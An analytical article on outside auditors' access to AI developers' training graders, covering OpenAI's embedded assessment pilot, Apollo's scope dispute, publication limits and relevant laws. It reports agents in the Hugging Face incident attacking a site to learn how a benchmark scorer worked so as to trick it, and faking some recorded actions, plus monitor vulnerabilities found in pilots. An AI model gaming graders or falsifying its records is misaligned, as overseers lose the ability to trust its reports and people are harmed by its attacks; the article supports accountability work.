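On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability. The table draws on the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The last column is an inference, since these terms don't mention graders.

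| Assessor | Subject | Access | What it could reveal about graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, and some researchers | Whether rewards favored such behavior, if the records include them |
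| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform | What a grader represents, if OpenAI includes one among the models |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test episodes, and monitoring records | Which answers scored well, if the episodes include scores |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents | How judges mark answers in those tests, if the tests use judges |

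OpenAI also lists source code among the resources assessors may receive if their evaluation needs it. That could include verifiers and the code that combines rewards.

However, these terms don't clearly give any of the four organizations even the lowest level of access to a training grader. Old scores in METR's episodes would help METR find wrong answers that earned high rewards, but it couldn't use them for a paired edit, which requires the grader to score the edited answer. METR's conclusions will also depend on whether it draws the episodes at random or OpenAI picks them.

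Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks from early December, and it plans a broader one in early 2027, though the details aren't final. Transluce isn't taking payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

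Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This process gives an auditor a useful way to press for access to graders. If OpenAI refused a request to query a reward model, readers would at least learn of the refusal.

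Goodfire's role is somewhat different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well have the deepest technical access of the four, but its part of the pilot is the least like an independent audit.

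### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

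*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls Apollo's claim a mischaracterization. OpenAI had said the pilot would give Apollo models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. The November terms refer to selected "models" and "checkpoints" in the plural, so a limit to part of one model's training would be narrower than what OpenAI described. These public statements don't settle who is right, though Apollo's reports may make this clearer.

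The difference would matter a great deal for an audit of graders. Suppose a model goes through four stages of reinforcement learning, with a verifier in the mathematics stage and a different reward model in each of the others. An assessor who saw only the mathematics stage could learn a lot about the verifier but nothing about the three reward models. Apollo wants to test whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight, and finding no such incentive in one stage would be little evidence that the other stages were free of it.

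Another critic, Nightingale founder Sydney Von Arx, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can speak with employees on a list OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts them, the assessors have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

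Talking with staff could be especially useful for learning which graders exist. An engineer might mention that the team replaced a judge halfway through a run, or that one set of tasks used an old reward model. An assessor who had only the records OpenAI selected might not know to ask about either.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, but Altman promised broader access, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

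### The Hugging Face inquiry

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in July shows how such terms work in practice. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for six days and answered seven agreed questions. They took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms.

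OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators give a longer period, starting on June 26, but say they focused mostly on July 7 to 13. Earlier incidents from training were out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems.

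An automated scorer was central to the incident. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to trick its scorer into passing them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The inquiry therefore examined behavior aimed at a grader, although this one was used for testing rather than training. Without the earlier incidents from training, the investigators would have had difficulty determining whether a training grader had previously rewarded similar behavior.

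OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and enough computing capacity to analyze them quickly. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Training records used to audit a grader may likewise have been false when the developer saved them, even if they are fingerprinted.

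### What assessors may publish

OpenAI has become more open about the limits of its terms. The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes sample contract clauses, with those of three later arrangements.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI can keep out of a report | What assessors can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| General terms, November 2025 | Anything it doesn't approve, including results from unreleased models | Little without approval, since the contract terms are confidential too |
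| Hugging Face inquiry | Any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms | The general scope and terms |
| Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable | How redactions affected the conclusions |
| Transluce | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | What OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

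These terms could be a serious obstacle to publishing an audit of a grader. The 2025 clauses treat as confidential the outputs of any OpenAI machine learning model that the public can't use. A reward model used for training is usually not released, so any scores an auditor got from it would be confidential, and the auditor would need written approval to publish even an average. The ban on Transluce publishing results from internal-only models could have the same effect. Transluce can give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, but the public would learn nothing about the grader from that.

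Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a reward model favored confident wrong answers, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or enough access to test the claim before publishing it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

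Redaction rights don't always do much damage. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US.

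Developers have reasonable grounds for some of these restrictions. Charnock and colleagues point out that people working on site learn things that aren't in any document, such as how engineers solve security problems, and may overhear conversations unrelated to their assessment. Someone auditing graders could learn how a company combines its rewards, which would be valuable to a rival. Another reason to delay reports about graders is that later models may exploit a published weakness.

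Volunteering for an audit could also expose a developer to legal risk. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An auditor's notes could similarly become evidence against the developer, while a developer that refused an audit would have no such notes to disclose. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could discourage companies from taking part. They suggest that evaluators warn the developer about legal demands for information and ask courts to protect sensitive material.

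They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. An audit would be much less credible if the developer could withdraw whenever it disliked the results. A narrow right to redact, with a public note about any redaction that affects the conclusions, would protect secrets without giving the developer a veto.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In March 2026, METR's pilot at Anthropic showed that access from inside can reveal weaknesses that outsiders would be unlikely to find. One person spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring of its AI agents. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later did a similar three-week test at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities, METR announced in October. Both exercises tested systems that monitor for bad behavior, not the graders used to train models.

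Anthropic's pledge doesn't seem to have led to a public program as detailed as OpenAI's. In mid-November, NPR still described the program as something the company had said it would set up. Anthropic has had outside reviews since the summer. METR reviewed two sections of its August 2026 risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research. But reviewing a written report doesn't let an auditor submit answers to a grader.

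There is less to report about Google DeepMind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Google DeepMind also provided one of its smaller models for the enclave trials in August. These arrangements covered models that answer questions or act as agents. A company could also use one of these models as a judge, but METR would need the judge's instructions to examine it in that role.

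Some developers have already given outsiders deep access to trained models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had given Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt employee-level access, and that Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models. Google DeepMind had published the weights of Gemma 3, which wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI offered a public service for further training with reinforcement learning, but customers supply their own graders, so the service doesn't reveal the ones OpenAI uses.

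### What the law can require

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a fairly strong power to demand access. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer complies with the law when the developer's documents aren't enough to tell. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. An independent auditor can't use this power unless the Commission appoints them.

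It is also unclear how far this power extends to graders. An ordinary reward model only produces a score, so it probably isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission might still be able to examine it by asking how the developer trained a general-purpose model. Source code could include verifiers and the code that combines rewards. The Act also requires developers to document their training methods and what they designed the model to optimize for, which is the closest it comes to requiring information about graders. A developer might meet this requirement in a few sentences without disclosing any scores.

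The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to ensure that qualified independent evaluators carry out model evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues explain. An evaluator could argue that testing a model properly requires access to its grader, but the duty to have models tested doesn't settle that question.

Two US states have passed rules that deal mainly with reports and compliance. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and, normally every three months, to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use. It doesn't give outside auditors a right to test models. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's rules. That auditor might examine a grader if the developer's safety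 framework made promises about it, such as that no grader reads the model's reasoning.

None of these provisions names reward models, judges or verifiers. Auditors who want access to a grader would have to argue that it falls under a broader term, such as training methods or source code, or get the developer to grant access by contract.

Contracts may soon become more common because the White House accord sets December 31 as the date for hiring auditors. OpenAI presents its November pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. A company could hire an auditor by December 31 and still limit the work to finished models, so the contract would need to specify which graders the audit covers and how much access the auditor gets to each.

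Bills in Congress could make access compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which could give a regulator leverage to ask for training records. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could query a reward model or inspect its training logs much more easily than remote testers could, if the final text let them choose what to examine. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so for now auditors depend mainly on what developers agree to.
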